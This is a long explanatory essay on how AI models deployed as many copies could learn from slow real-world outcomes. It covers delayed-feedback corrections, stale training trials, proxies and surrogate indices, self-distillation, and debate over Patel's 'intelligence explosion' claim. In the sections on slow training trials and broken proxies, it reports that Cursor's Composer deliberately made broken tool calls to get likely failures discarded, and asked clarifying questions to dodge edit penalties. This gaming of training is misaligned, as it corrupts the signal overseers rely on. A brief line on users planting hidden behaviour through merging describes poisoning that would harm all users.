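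*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) proposes a correction that later work on advertising builds on. The correction uses one model to predict whether a customer will ever buy and another to predict how long the purchase will take. A customer who has not bought counts as a failure once the usual delay has passed, but has little effect on training before then.

Let p be the share of customers who eventually buy, and F(t) the share of those purchases that arrive by day t. Then:

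share of customers with a recorded sale by day t = p × F(t)

chance that a customer with no sale by day t will still buy = p(1 − F(t)) / (1 − pF(t))

For approach A, F(10) is 1, so a customer who has not bought by day 10 never will. For approach B, F(10) is 0, so the chance that such a customer will buy is still p. The correction therefore keeps the operator from concluding that B sells nothing, but the operator still can't learn that B closes 50% of sales, because the estimate would require dividing zero sales by an F of zero. Unless an earlier signal can stand in for the sale, the operator has to keep using B until day 60.

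The correction is more useful when sales are spread out over time. Suppose approach C also closes 50%, but its delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days. About 28.3% of its sales arrive by day 10, so its recorded success rate is 14.2%, still less than half of A's. Dividing 14.2% by 0.283 gives the true rate of 50%.

More copies can now save time. An estimate made on day 10 needs about six times as many trials to be as precise as one made after all the sales are in, and an estimate made on day 1 needs about 60 times as many. A large fleet could run that many trials. But both early estimates depend on knowing how C's delays are distributed.

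That knowledge has to come from trials that someone followed to the end. The 14% on day 10 fits a final rate of 50% with a mean delay of 30 days, but also one of 92% with a mean delay of 60 days. The timing of the first sales could distinguish the two if we knew the delays were exponential. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018) write in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* that real delays often aren't exponential and that their pattern varies between customers and advertisements. Their model learns the shape of the delay curve from the data, and it predicted sales on real data better than a model that assumed exponential delays.

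Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they estimate how many patients a treatment cures. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) explains that patients who would relapse after a study ends look the same as cured patients. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) suggests treating a study as long enough if it covers, for example, 99% of the relapses that will ever happen. By that standard, the operator would have to follow some of approach C's customers for 138 days, although the average sale takes 30 days.

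The operator could do this once and then use the delay curve for many quick updates, as long as the updates don't change the delays. Suppose a new version of C persuades customers to buy sooner but doesn't persuade more of them to buy, so that 40% of its sales arrive by day 10. By then, 20% of its trials would have recorded a sale, and the old curve would put the final rate at 71% instead of the true 50%. Training would then favour versions that sell sooner, even if they don't sell more. To prevent this, the operator needs to follow a sample of trials from each new version to the end, even if most updates don't wait for them.

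Later methods differ mainly in how they use the early results. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, weight each example. For approach C on day 10, each recorded sale would count as about 3.5 successes and each customer without a sale as 0.58 of a failure. The weighted totals of successes and failures would then be equal, which matches the true rate of 50%. They report that their method did better than the existing method on stored data and in live use.

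*Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) divides the waiting time into periods and trains a separate predictor for each. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) extends this method. Each predictor estimates the chance of a sale in its period among customers who had not bought by the start of it, and can learn from a trial as soon as that period ends. For approach C, the chances would be about 14% for the first ten days, 20% for days 11 to 30 and 27% after that. These give a final rate of 1 − (0.86 × 0.80 × 0.73), or about 50%.

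The predictor for the first ten days can learn from trials that began ten days ago, but the predictor for the last period still reflects customers from months earlier. Tejera Vicente and colleagues' method predicted sales about as well as Yasui and Fujita's method on data from a private company and from Criteo.

### The cost of acting while outcomes are pending

Copies keep acting while the operator waits, and they repeat any mistake in their policy until its outcomes arrive. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) calculates how much this adds to regret, the payoff lost by not always choosing the best option. The increase depends on G, the largest number of outcomes pending at any time.

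In a *stochastic* problem, each option's average payoff stays the same and only luck varies:

regret ≤ (regret without delay) + constant × G

A late outcome is still valid when it arrives, so the learner pays only for what it did while waiting. In an *adversarial* problem, payoffs can change in any way, including the worst possible way for the learner. The limit for n trials is then:

regret ≤ (G + 1) × (regret without delay over n/(G + 1) trials)

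The proof runs several learners side by side, each of which makes one choice and then pauses until its outcome arrives. With G outcomes pending, this takes G + 1 learners, so each learns from only a small share of the trials. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of trials, the delay multiplies it by √(G + 1). For a million trials with 10,000 outcomes pending and a regret of 1,000 without delay, the upper bounds on regret are about 11,000 in the stochastic case and 100,000 in the adversarial one, ignoring constants.

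Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, refine both results. With stable payoffs, the delay adds about G times the average gap between the options and the best one, apart from a logarithmic factor. This is roughly what a learner would lose by choosing at random until the first outcomes arrived. When payoffs can change, the best possible regret for K options and T trials is about:

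√(KT) + √D

Here D is the sum of all the delays, measured in trials. Delay adds to regret instead of multiplying it, but the added amount grows with the number of trials. With 100 options, a million trials and 10,000 outcomes pending, the formula limits regret to about 110,000. The older limit is about a million, as large as the number of trials, so it guarantees nothing.

The method of Schlisselberg and colleagues does not require knowing in advance whether payoffs are stable. It keeps trying dropped options, but less often, and switches to a more cautious method if their results no longer fit a stable average. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) proves similar limits for tasks with several steps.

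By Little's law, the number of pending outcomes is proportional to the number of copies in the fleet. When outcomes take 30 days, 10,000 copies have 1.5 million trials awaiting outcomes, so a new version that loses one sale per 100 trials will have lost 15,000 sales by the time its first outcomes arrive, or 150,000 if there are 100,000 copies.

The larger fleet also makes more sales, so the loss per trial is the same. With stable payoffs, the average loss per trial from delay is the average gap multiplied by the ratio of latency to total running time. With changing payoffs, the loss, as a share of the largest possible payoff, is about the square root of the ratio of latency to running time. For 30-day outcomes over a year, these losses are 8% of the average gap and 29% of the largest payoff, leaving out constants. Neither figure depends on the number of copies. Adding copies reduces the regret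 from noisy outcomes but not from delay.

An operator can limit the damage by giving a new version to only 1% of copies at first. The mistake would then lose 150 sales in the first 30 days instead of 15,000. But those copies would take 78 days to start the 39,000 trials needed to detect a one-point difference reliably.

### How stale an outcome can be

When a slow outcome arrives, the policy that produced it may be many versions old. The probability ratio described earlier corrects for this gap one action at a time, so an exact correction for a whole trial multiplies the ratios of all its actions. In a trial with 200 actions, a ratio of 1.05 for each action would make the trial count more than 17,000 times, while a ratio of 0.95 would make it hardly count at all. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the product drifts exponentially as trials get longer.

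Common methods avoid the product by applying a clipped ratio to each token separately. This makes updates steadier, but it ignores that the new policy might never have reached the later situations in the trial. The clipping range is also hard to choose when a batch contains trials of different ages. According to *Stale but Stable* (2026), a narrow range limits learning from the many reliable tokens, while a wide one gives very stale tokens as much influence as reliable ones.

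Many systems also discard trials from versions older than a set limit. When outcomes are slow, this can bring back the bias of judging by early results. At one update every five hours, a limit of 50 updates would keep all of approach A's sales and none of B's.

Experiments suggest that language models can learn from fairly stale trials if the training method is designed for them. *GAC* (2026) tested a method called Gradient Alignment Control on trials that were 16 updates old. A model with 8 billion weights averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8% when trained on fresh trials. Other correction methods scored 4 to 5 points lower. At 32 updates, ordinary GRPO collapsed, but Gradient Alignment Control remained stable.

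Zhao and colleagues kept training stable with trials that were 50 updates old. They focused on the critic, because stale trials bias its reward predictions toward the old policy. Their method applies the probability ratios to only a limited stretch of each trial and uses the actual reward for the rest, which keeps the product of the ratios from growing out of control. Each training step took less than half as long as it did when training waited for fresh trials. Self-distillation also worked with trials 50 updates old in the prototype by Fallah and colleagues.

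If the practical limit is between 16 and 50 updates, an operator with 30-day outcomes could update the policy every 14 hours to two days. With outcomes that take a year, the interval would be one to three weeks. Slow outcomes would then limit how often the policy can change, but the operator wouldn't have to stop and wait for them.

These intervals are rough guesses, because none of the experiments used slow outcomes. Their trials became stale within hours or days as the model kept training, and the world stayed the same during that time. A probability ratio can correct for changes in the policy but not for changes in the customers. One production release may also combine many of the small updates that the experiments counted, which would make the safe interval longer.

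### Slow trials in a training batch

Training on simulated tasks also has this problem, because some trials take much longer than others. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a training system from the Chinese company Meituan, reports that the longest 1% of answers were more than ten times as long as the median. If training waits for the whole batch, most processors sit idle while a few finish the longest answers. Adding processors doesn't help much, because a model writes each answer one token at a time.

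Some systems start more trials than they need and drop the slowest. Hu and colleagues object that long answers often contain the reasoning the model most needs to learn. Dropping them also distorts the comparison between attempts that GRPO relies on. A model may learn to get its failures dropped, as with the slow tool calls Feng describes. Jackson and colleagues report a similar case at Cursor, which at first discarded trials with invalid tool calls. Its model, Composer, began making broken calls on purpose in tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those trials as failures.

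With *partial rollouts*, the system pauses each unfinished trial when new weights are ready, then continues it with the new version. This keeps the work already done on long trials and leaves no processor idle, but the model must reprocess all the text so far because its stored results came from the old weights. Different parts of the same answer will also come from different versions, so the training program needs to record which version chose each token.

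DORA instead lets each trial finish with the model version that started it. Some machines keep running older versions while others start new trials with the latest one, and the training program uses each trial as it finishes. Compared with waiting for each batch to finish, this made training up to 2.12 times as fast in tests on public benchmarks. In production, on a model with about 500 billion weights, generating the trials was up to 6.2 times as fast.

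*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the staleness that builds up while a trial runs from what builds up while a finished trial waits to be used in training. Its system shortens the wait by filtering out surplus finished trials. That would help little with a six-month project, because almost all the staleness would build up before the outcome arrived.

Even DORA sometimes has to wait for its slowest trial. It allows only a fixed number of versions at once and can't retire the oldest until all of that version's trials finish. If it allowed 50 versions, a single six-month project would limit the system to about one new version every four days.

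Partial rollouts would remove that limit by letting the copy switch to new weights during the project. If the operator released a version every five hours, almost 900 versions would work on the project in turn, and they would all share a single final outcome.

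## Early signals and simulation in place of slow outcomes

If a six-month project produces its only outcome at the end, the operator needs another way to judge the work before then. One option is a *proxy*, an early signal that stands in for a later outcome. A model can also learn from its own judgement when it has extra information, or practise in a simulation that gives results quickly.

### Combining early measures

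Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, predict a slow outcome from several early measures at once. They use two sets of data. One comes from a new experiment and contains early measures for people who did and did not receive some treatment. The other consists of older records with the same early measures and the final outcome. The *surrogate index* is the average final outcome in the older records for people with given early measures and background:

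surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

Y is the final outcome, S is the set of early measures, and X is each person's background before the treatment. The predicted effect of the treatment is the average index among people who received it minus the average among those who did not.

Suppose an operator wants customers to keep a subscription for a year. In older records, the retention rate is 4 percentage points higher for each extra day of use in the first week and 10 points lower for each complaint. A new way of welcoming customers adds half a day of use and 0.1 complaints per customer. After a week, the operator can predict that it will raise retention by 0.5 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 1 percentage point.

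The method assumes that people received the treatment at random, at least among those with the same background. It also assumes that the treatment affects the final outcome only through the early measures. If the new welcome promised a feature that customers found missing in month six, their first week of use would not show the damage. The early measures must also predict the final outcome equally well in both sets of data.

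Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a job-training programme for people on welfare in California. In a trial in Riverside, 4,405 people could use the programme and 1,040 could not. Over nine years, it raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Without using this result, they tried to predict it from early employment, earnings and welfare payments. They used records of 13,725 people at three other sites to link those measures to employment over nine years.

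| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After six quarters, the index was close to the nine-year result, while the effect measured by then was nearly twice as large because the programme's benefit later faded. With only one quarter of data, the index was far too low, yet its standard error of just 0.3 points made the estimate look precise.

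After six quarters, the early measures passed a test of whether they captured the programme's whole effect. But later employment in Riverside was about 1.1 points lower than among people at the other sites with the same early measures and background, and this gap was too large to be chance. It would cancel out of the comparison if it was the same with and without the programme; otherwise, the close match was partly luck. Without assuming that the sites were comparable, Athey and colleagues could only place the effect between −7.6 and 19.4 points.

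The index would have shortened the wait for results in Riverside by seven and a half years, but only with nine years of records from elsewhere. An operator giving its copies a new kind of job may have no such records.

### How well early measures work in practice

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. The participants agreed that short and long experiments rarely show effects in opposite directions. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest proxy, an early measurement of the outcome itself.

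GAIN is consistent with this, since its early effect had the right sign but the wrong size. Knowing the sign is often enough to decide whether to keep a change that costs nothing. An operator choosing between two good changes, or deciding whether one is worth its cost, also needs to know the size of the effect.

 

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that a policy chosen to raise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. But estimates from a surrogate index matched the effect on 18-month revenue once one month of data was available.

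Some early measures point the wrong way. Sigerson and colleagues describe a test in which Facebook turned off some of its quality signals, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active.

An average can also hide a decline among the customers who matter most. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes this as one form of the "surrogate paradox". Suppose a change adds an hour of weekly use for 80 loyal customers and removes half an hour for 20 who are close to cancelling. Average use rises by 0.7 hours, but the only customers who were likely to leave are now more likely to leave.

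### Learning from partial outcomes

Some slow outcomes arrive piece by piece. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) aimed to recommend podcasts that Spotify listeners would keep playing. The outcome was the number of days a listener played a show in the 60 days after discovering it.

The model first learns how listening on each day relates to later listening, using complete 60-day histories of older shows. For a new show, it starts with an estimate based on those histories and revises it daily. It also tracks how uncertain each estimate is. To choose a recommendation, the algorithm draws a plausible value for every show from its current estimates and picks the show with the highest value, so shows with uncertain estimates still get some listeners.

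In a simulation with 200 real shows, an algorithm that judged shows only by whether listeners returned on the second day kept making poor choices. An algorithm that waited for the full outcome did about as badly until day 60. The algorithm that used partial outcomes did almost as well as one that could see all 60 days of results immediately. When Zhang and colleagues removed what it had learned from older shows, it did no better than the algorithm that waited.

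Spotify then tested the prediction model on its users for two months, without the deliberate exploration. For recently released shows, days of listening per recommendation rose by more than 50% compared with a system that waited 60 days for full outcomes. For all shows on the same part of the home page, the gain was 7%, probably because the comparison system already had full outcomes for older shows.

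More listeners make the early data less noisy, but they can't add information that early data lack. Suppose the true 60-day averages of different shows have a standard deviation of 4 days, and a show's average over the first ten days has a correlation of 0.9 with its 60-day average. Even with unlimited listeners, the uncertainty in a show's 60-day average would still have a standard deviation of 4 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 1.7 days, until more time passes.

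### Estimating value along the way

A *value estimate* predicts the final outcome from the current situation. If a model estimates a lawsuit's chance of success at 40% before a hearing and 55% after it, training can credit the copy's work at the hearing with the 15-point increase before any verdict. The critics described earlier do this within a training trial. The estimate is useful only if the model has learned from enough similar cases that have finished.

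Value estimates can sometimes combine results from short stages into a long forecast. Suppose an operator wants to know how a new service policy affects subscriptions over a year. The copies use the policy for one month with twelve groups of customers, one for each month of the first year of a subscription. In each group, 95% renew, compared with 93% under the old policy. The predicted share of new customers who stay all year is 0.95¹², or 54%, compared with 42% under the old policy.

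The operator gets this forecast after one month because customers at all twelve stages supply data at the same time. The forecast holds only if each customer's recorded situation includes everything from their past that affects the next renewal. Customers may tire of the new policy over eleven months, for example, and one month of data would not show it.

### Self-distillation

*On-policy self-distillation* uses the same model as student and teacher. The student attempts a task with the usual information. The teacher sees the same attempt plus something extra, such as feedback, a solution or the record of a long session. It does not write its own answer. It calculates how probable each next token would be with the extra information, and training moves the student's probabilities toward those:

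loss = average over tokens of D(student without the extra information ‖ teacher with it)

D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. Suppose a server fails and the student gives "restart it" a probability of 0.8 and "read the log" 0.2. A teacher that has seen reading the log solve this problem before gives the same actions 0.3 and 0.7. D is then 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. Training makes the student more likely to read the log.

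This gives feedback on every token without a final reward, but it works only if the extra information improves the model's judgement. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the idea relies on a model sometimes being able to judge a continuation better than it can produce one unaided.

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models over repeated rounds in two text games whose rules the models had to discover. Each round, a model played, wrote down general lessons and was then trained to act as if those lessons were in its context. Success rose from round to round, and after training the model did better without the lessons in context than it had with them before. The models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, and they saw the result of every move immediately.

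In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) used a related method on 749 software tasks. The teacher read the record of earlier attempts and, at each recorded step, wrote what it would do next. The student then learned to produce those decisions without seeing the record.

| Method | Success on the software tasks |
|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% |
| Experience in context | 76.4% |
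| Training directly on the records | 8.0% |
| Training on the teacher's decisions | 51.4% |

Training on the teacher's decisions kept 64.8% of the gain from having the experience in context. Reinforcement learning reached 17.7% with 9.6 times as many trials. The main test reused the tasks that supplied the experience, so these figures mostly measure how well the method stores lessons and are weaker evidence of how it would perform on new tasks.

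Needing fewer trials may not shorten the wait. Gou and colleagues collected experience by having each attempt build on earlier ones, so with slow feedback each attempt would have to wait for the previous one's result. A large fleet could run reinforcement learning's extra trials in parallel, but that method also needs successive updates.

Self-distillation has trouble teaching behaviour that the student never tries, because the teacher evaluates only the student's own attempts. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) found that on cases where every attempt had failed, self-distillation brought only marginal gains, while training on text from the teacher helped substantially more.

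Long tasks can also make training unstable. In his AI Engineer talk, Malde reports this for a model with around 120 billion weights on tasks with 50 to 100 tool calls. The student drifted so far from what the teacher would have done that the constant corrections taught it to hesitate, and it used words like "wait" and "but" more often. One remedy was to make steps where the two disagreed strongly count less in training.

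The student can also learn a bad shortcut from the teacher's extra information. If the teacher is told that a user's login has expired, the student may learn to assume expired logins without investigating. Malde's company has another model rewrite that information as advice to search the logs. Malde says the method beat reinforcement learning on long office tasks with these remedies, but he gives no scores.

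When outcomes are slow, even a long session may end before the relevant evidence appears. A copy could spend a week reorganising a client's database and conclude that its design works well. Self-distillation could pass that conclusion to every other copy long before the design failed under heavier use. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel imagines users approving or rejecting a week of work before the model learns from it. That would catch mistakes visible within a week but could miss those that appear later.

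### Practising in a simulation

A *world model* predicts what will happen after each action, so a copy can practise without acting in the real world. Patel's example is EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari video games. For each step in the real game, it played dozens of simulated ones. After two hours with a new game, it would probably beat a human beginner who had practised for as long.

Patel suggests that language models could do something similar by writing practice environments based on what they have seen at work, then training in them. He calls this "dreaming" and considers it speculative. Unlike Anthropic's feature of the same name, it would change the model's weights as well as its notes.

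A simulation can replace slow rounds with fast ones. If a simulated year takes ten minutes, a task that needs 17 year-long rounds would take about three hours instead of 17 years. But the simulation has to model correctly how each stage leads to the next, including stages that no copy has reached.

Small errors add up over a long simulation. If each simulated step has a 99% chance of being realistic, only 37% of 100-step trials will be realistic throughout. Gou and colleagues give this as a reason against long trials in which a language model simulates the replies of a text-based environment. One alternative is to start from a recorded moment and simulate only a few steps. Their method stops even sooner, after the teacher's next decision, so it needs no simulated replies.

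Short simulations of this kind avoid much of the error but can't show what happens a year later. One could use a value estimate to score the situation at the end of each simulation, but that estimate would again have to come from finished trials.

Software is easier to simulate than people. Jackson and colleagues say the user who directs the work is the hardest part of Composer's simulated coding tasks to reproduce. An engineer can check a copy of a program against the original within seconds, but checking a simulated customer's decision to renew after a year takes a year, unless existing records include customers in the same situation.

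### When training breaks the proxy

A proxy that predicted outcomes well in the past may stop doing so once a model trains on it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform that finds a link between use on day 7 and use on day 60. If the platform then sends a notification every seven days, more people will open the product on day 7 without forming a habit.

Choosing the version with the highest proxy score can overstate how good that version is. Suppose an operator compares 1,000 versions of a policy, and both their true effects and the proxy's errors have a standard deviation of one point. If the effects and errors are normally distributed and independent, the version with the highest score will appear about 4.6 points better than average but will actually be about 2.3 points better. Running more trials of each version would not help, because the error comes from a mismatch between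 the proxy and the outcome.

Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it searches for behaviour that earns reward. For example, Composer made the deliberately broken tool calls described earlier, which kept likely failures out of its training data.

In a second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so asking a question could not earn a penalty for bad code. This behaviour was harder to spot because users do want questions when a request is unclear. However, the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking. Jackson and colleagues say the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. They noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

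Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, and that each attempt works like a bug report. That is plausible when users respond within an hour, but if the harm takes a year to appear, the report comes a year late. Monitoring can still catch some cases sooner, as it did with the questions, but only if someone is tracking the behaviour that changes.

### How often an operator can recalibrate

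Models can be updated before final outcomes arrive. At Spotify, the models in the test learned from new data on a regular schedule, even though the full outcome took 60 days to observe. An operator can recalculate the link between a proxy and its outcome every day as old trials finish. But with 60-day outcomes, today's calculation is based on what copies did 60 days ago.

When the operator finds that a proxy no longer predicts outcomes after training and replaces it, they must wait 60 days for trials from the retrained policy to finish before they know whether the new proxy still does. The operator can therefore make and check only about six such corrections a year, or one a year if outcomes take a year, regardless of how many copies are running.

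Between checks, the operator can limit how far the policy moves from the last version whose final outcomes are known. A tighter limit makes the proxy less likely to fail unnoticed, but it also slows learning, so slow outcomes can hold back even a fleet that updates every few hours.

More copies do help the operator learn more from each check. Sigerson and colleagues say that building a surrogate index from experiments alone takes at least one long experiment for each measure in the index, and that many organisations have too few. A fleet could run these experiments at the same time. Twenty experiments the size of the earlier one-point sales test would need about 1.6 million trials. If each outcome takes 30 days to arrive, 10,000 copies would finish them in about 61 days and 100,000 copies in about 33 days.

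The resulting index would still apply mainly to changes like those in the experiments. Sigerson and colleagues warn that an index learned from tests of notifications could be very misleading for tests of how a platform ranks its content, and that even an index for notifications goes out of date as the notifications change.

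## The claim that merged experience would master every job

In an essay about when AI will be able to do most office work, Patel (2025) argued that once a model can learn on the job as people do, its copies could combine what they learn across the whole economy. A model with copies in every occupation could in principle learn all of them at once, and might quickly become a *superintelligence*, far more capable than any person. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thought it could happen without further progress in algorithms.

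The argument needs four premises. Patel states the first three and takes the fourth for granted:

1. Copies of one model work in every kind of job.
2. Each copy learns from its work as a person would.
3. The operator can merge what the copies learn into one model.
4. A large volume of merged experience can replace years of experience.

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily as a human does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Patel's essay and put his own date at the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up the research by then. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that even after a breakthrough in learning well from little data, AI capability might not rise quickly, because such learning might take so much computing.

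### Getting copies into every job

A copy can learn from a job only after someone trusts it with the work. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel says he expects practice on tasks with checkable answers to make models competent enough to start. Copies would then take on work slightly beyond what they had practised, and each update would prepare them to go a little further. If a user judges the results once a week, as in his example, the model can take at most 52 such steps a year, however many copies are running.

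Patel thinks employers would adopt capable AI much faster than they hire people. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that a copy could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes, and that an employer who had tested one copy would know what to expect from the next. He takes slow adoption as a sign that current models are not good enough.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. Widespread use may require new laws and changes in how firms work, and they find that it is slow where mistakes can endanger people. Prospect reports that they expect AI to take decades to transform most fields. Their evidence includes hospital systems for predicting sepsis, which often failed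 in real use, and self-driving cars, which were delayed for years by unusual situations on the road. According to O'Reilly, Narayanan thinks that even self-improving AI would follow the same pattern.

Merged experience should help self-driving cars handle unusual situations, since the whole fleet could learn from one car's encounter. But the cars can't encounter those situations until they are allowed to drive. Similarly, if hospitals keep AI copies away from patients, no amount of office experience will show the model how those patients respond to treatment.

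Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 interview with Patel. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. Individual programmers adopted Anthropic's coding tool many months before large companies, which first had to get through legal and security reviews.

### Whether copies need to learn as people do

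Amodei also doubts that AI needs to learn on the job to transform the economy. A new programmer may take six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context and start work. He thinks broad training and long contexts may be enough for most of the economic effect, though he also sees a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

Patel replies that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of what a newcomer needs to know. A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site describes a job without such a record. When a designer left the reader's company, more than 1,000 hours of conversations and shared understanding left with him, and his replacement was expected to need 6 to 12 months to catch up. The reader adds that even experienced salespeople often need 12 to 24 months to become fully effective at a new company.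 Some of that time probably goes into winning customers' trust, which better records would not speed up.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that Patel is wrong to expect AI to learn the way people do. Lambert thinks that larger versions of current systems, with more context and better memory, will produce results indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, likewise thinks that notes, software tools and occasional retraining can achieve much more than Patel thinks. He points out that employers spend years training people, while few have made a comparable effort to train an AI for one job.

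If Lambert and Amodei are right, the operator could do without much of the on-the-job learning that Patel describes. Slow outcomes would still matter, because a model can read everything a company has written without finding out whether next year's product will sell. Amodei wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that the physical world limits the speed of learning, both in context and through training.

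### Merging different lessons

Merging is easiest when all copies are learning the same thing, as with Cursor's suggested edits. Patel knows of no deployed model that uses weight updates to learn different things for different users. A single session provides far too little data for such an update, though a person can learn plenty from it.

A firm that runs 50 copies, each completing five trials a day, gets 250 outcomes a day. In the mathematics experiment by Li and colleagues, a model needed about 123,000 answers to reach its target. The firm would need about 16 months to collect that many outcomes. Its tasks might be easier or harder to learn than competition mathematics, but a method that needed so much data would be useless for teaching a copy how the firm handles a new client.

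In *Thoughts on AI progress*, Patel passes on a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised copies would do the work, and a central model would periodically learn from all of them through distillation. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel concedes that combining many separately updated versions may be harder than updating one user's version. He expects researchers to solve this but does not say how. He also warns that a malicious user might plant a hidden behaviour that merging would spread to everyone.

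Pooling could help with catastrophic forgetting. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that developers have usually avoided it by mixing their training data instead of presenting one task after another. A fleet working in many jobs at once supplies such a mixture every day. The operator would still need to keep records of work that has become rare, or the model could forget how to do it.

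Baseten (2026) argues that the cost of continual learning grows with the range of things a model has to remember, and that specialised models are therefore the practical choice. Baseten sells services for running customers' models, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion.

### Knowledge that belongs to one workplace

Some lessons are of little use outside the place where a copy learned them. Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a standard image-recognition problem, but the answer depends on how her laboratory prepares its slides. A human assistant learns the task from a few corrections, whereas building a separate training process for each such task would not be worthwhile.

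Local lessons can also contradict each other. One shop may refund any purchase below $100 without asking questions, while another requires a receipt above $20. A merged model that averaged the two policies would be wrong in both shops. The model has to look up the rules of the shop it is working for, so weight updates from other shops can't replace local notes.

The essay *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* distinguishes a model's general understanding of the world from its knowledge of the current situation. If a company trains a new release each month on successful coding sessions, the releases may become much better at programming, but their training won't include what a particular team decided yesterday.

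Each workplace could instead have its own weights. The founders of the start-up Engram, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, imagine that everyone will have a personal model that is always training. Patel estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 uses its processors efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A large company could keep its own version that busy, but a single user with a fully separate set of weights might pay over 100 times as much for the same computation. Small adapters, like the one in the prototype by Fallah and colleagues, would reduce that cost if they could hold enough of what the user needs.

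A model may still learn from merged experience how to pick up local facts quickly. After its copies have started work at thousands of firms, it could identify which documents to read first, whom to ask and which mistakes newcomers make. Another reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggests testing whether models trained in more environments pick up new tasks faster without further training. If they do, each copy could start like an experienced salesperson at a new company, who knows the trade but not yet the customers.

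### What the millionth copy adds

Patel himself expects diminishing returns from adding copies. In his example, the first thousand copies working as consultants each learn a lot and the next thousand learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He would not be surprised if the gains followed a *power law*, in which each tenfold increase in copies reduces errors by the same proportion.

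If, as an illustration, errors were proportional to the number of copies raised to the power of −0.1, having ten times as many copies would cut errors by 21%, and halving them would take about a thousand times as many copies. Failures in the 96-robot experiment fell much faster as the fleet grew, but those robots were all learning the same few tasks.

A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site accepts that consulting may offer few surprises but thinks many other jobs have a long tail of rare situations. The commenter expects that in AI research or physical work, even the billionth copy would see something important that all the others missed.

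Patel and the commenter can both be right. Suppose each copy completes 1,000 trials. In one job, the frequency of the k-th most common kind of case is proportional to 1/k². In another, it is proportional to 1/k^1.1, so rare cases make up much more of the work. The table gives the approximate share of further trials that would involve a kind of case no copy has seen.

| Frequency of the k-th kind of case | After 1,000 copies | After a million copies |
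|---|---|---|
| 1/k² (few rare cases) | 0.07% | 0.002% |
| 1/k^1.1 (many rare cases) | 32% | 17% |

In the job with few rare cases, the millionth copy has about a 2% chance of meeting anything new in its 1,000 trials. In the job with many, it meets about 170 new kinds of case, so about one trial in six still involves something unfamiliar to the entire fleet. Additional copies remain useful because they keep finding new cases, but this means the fleet can't master the job through volume alone. The model also has to work out unfamiliar cases from familiar ones.

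In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Javed, his former student, argue more broadly that the world is far more complex than any AI system or simulator, so a system has to keep updating its approximations.

Patel has also changed his view of competition. In December 2025 he expected no company to gain a runaway lead from continual learning, because rivals would copy the method and earlier data advantages had not lasted. By mid-2026 he expected the best model to attract more users, learn more from them and pull further ahead. Strongly diminishing returns would weaken that effect. With the exponent of 0.1, a company with ten times as many copies as its rival would make only 21% fewer errors.

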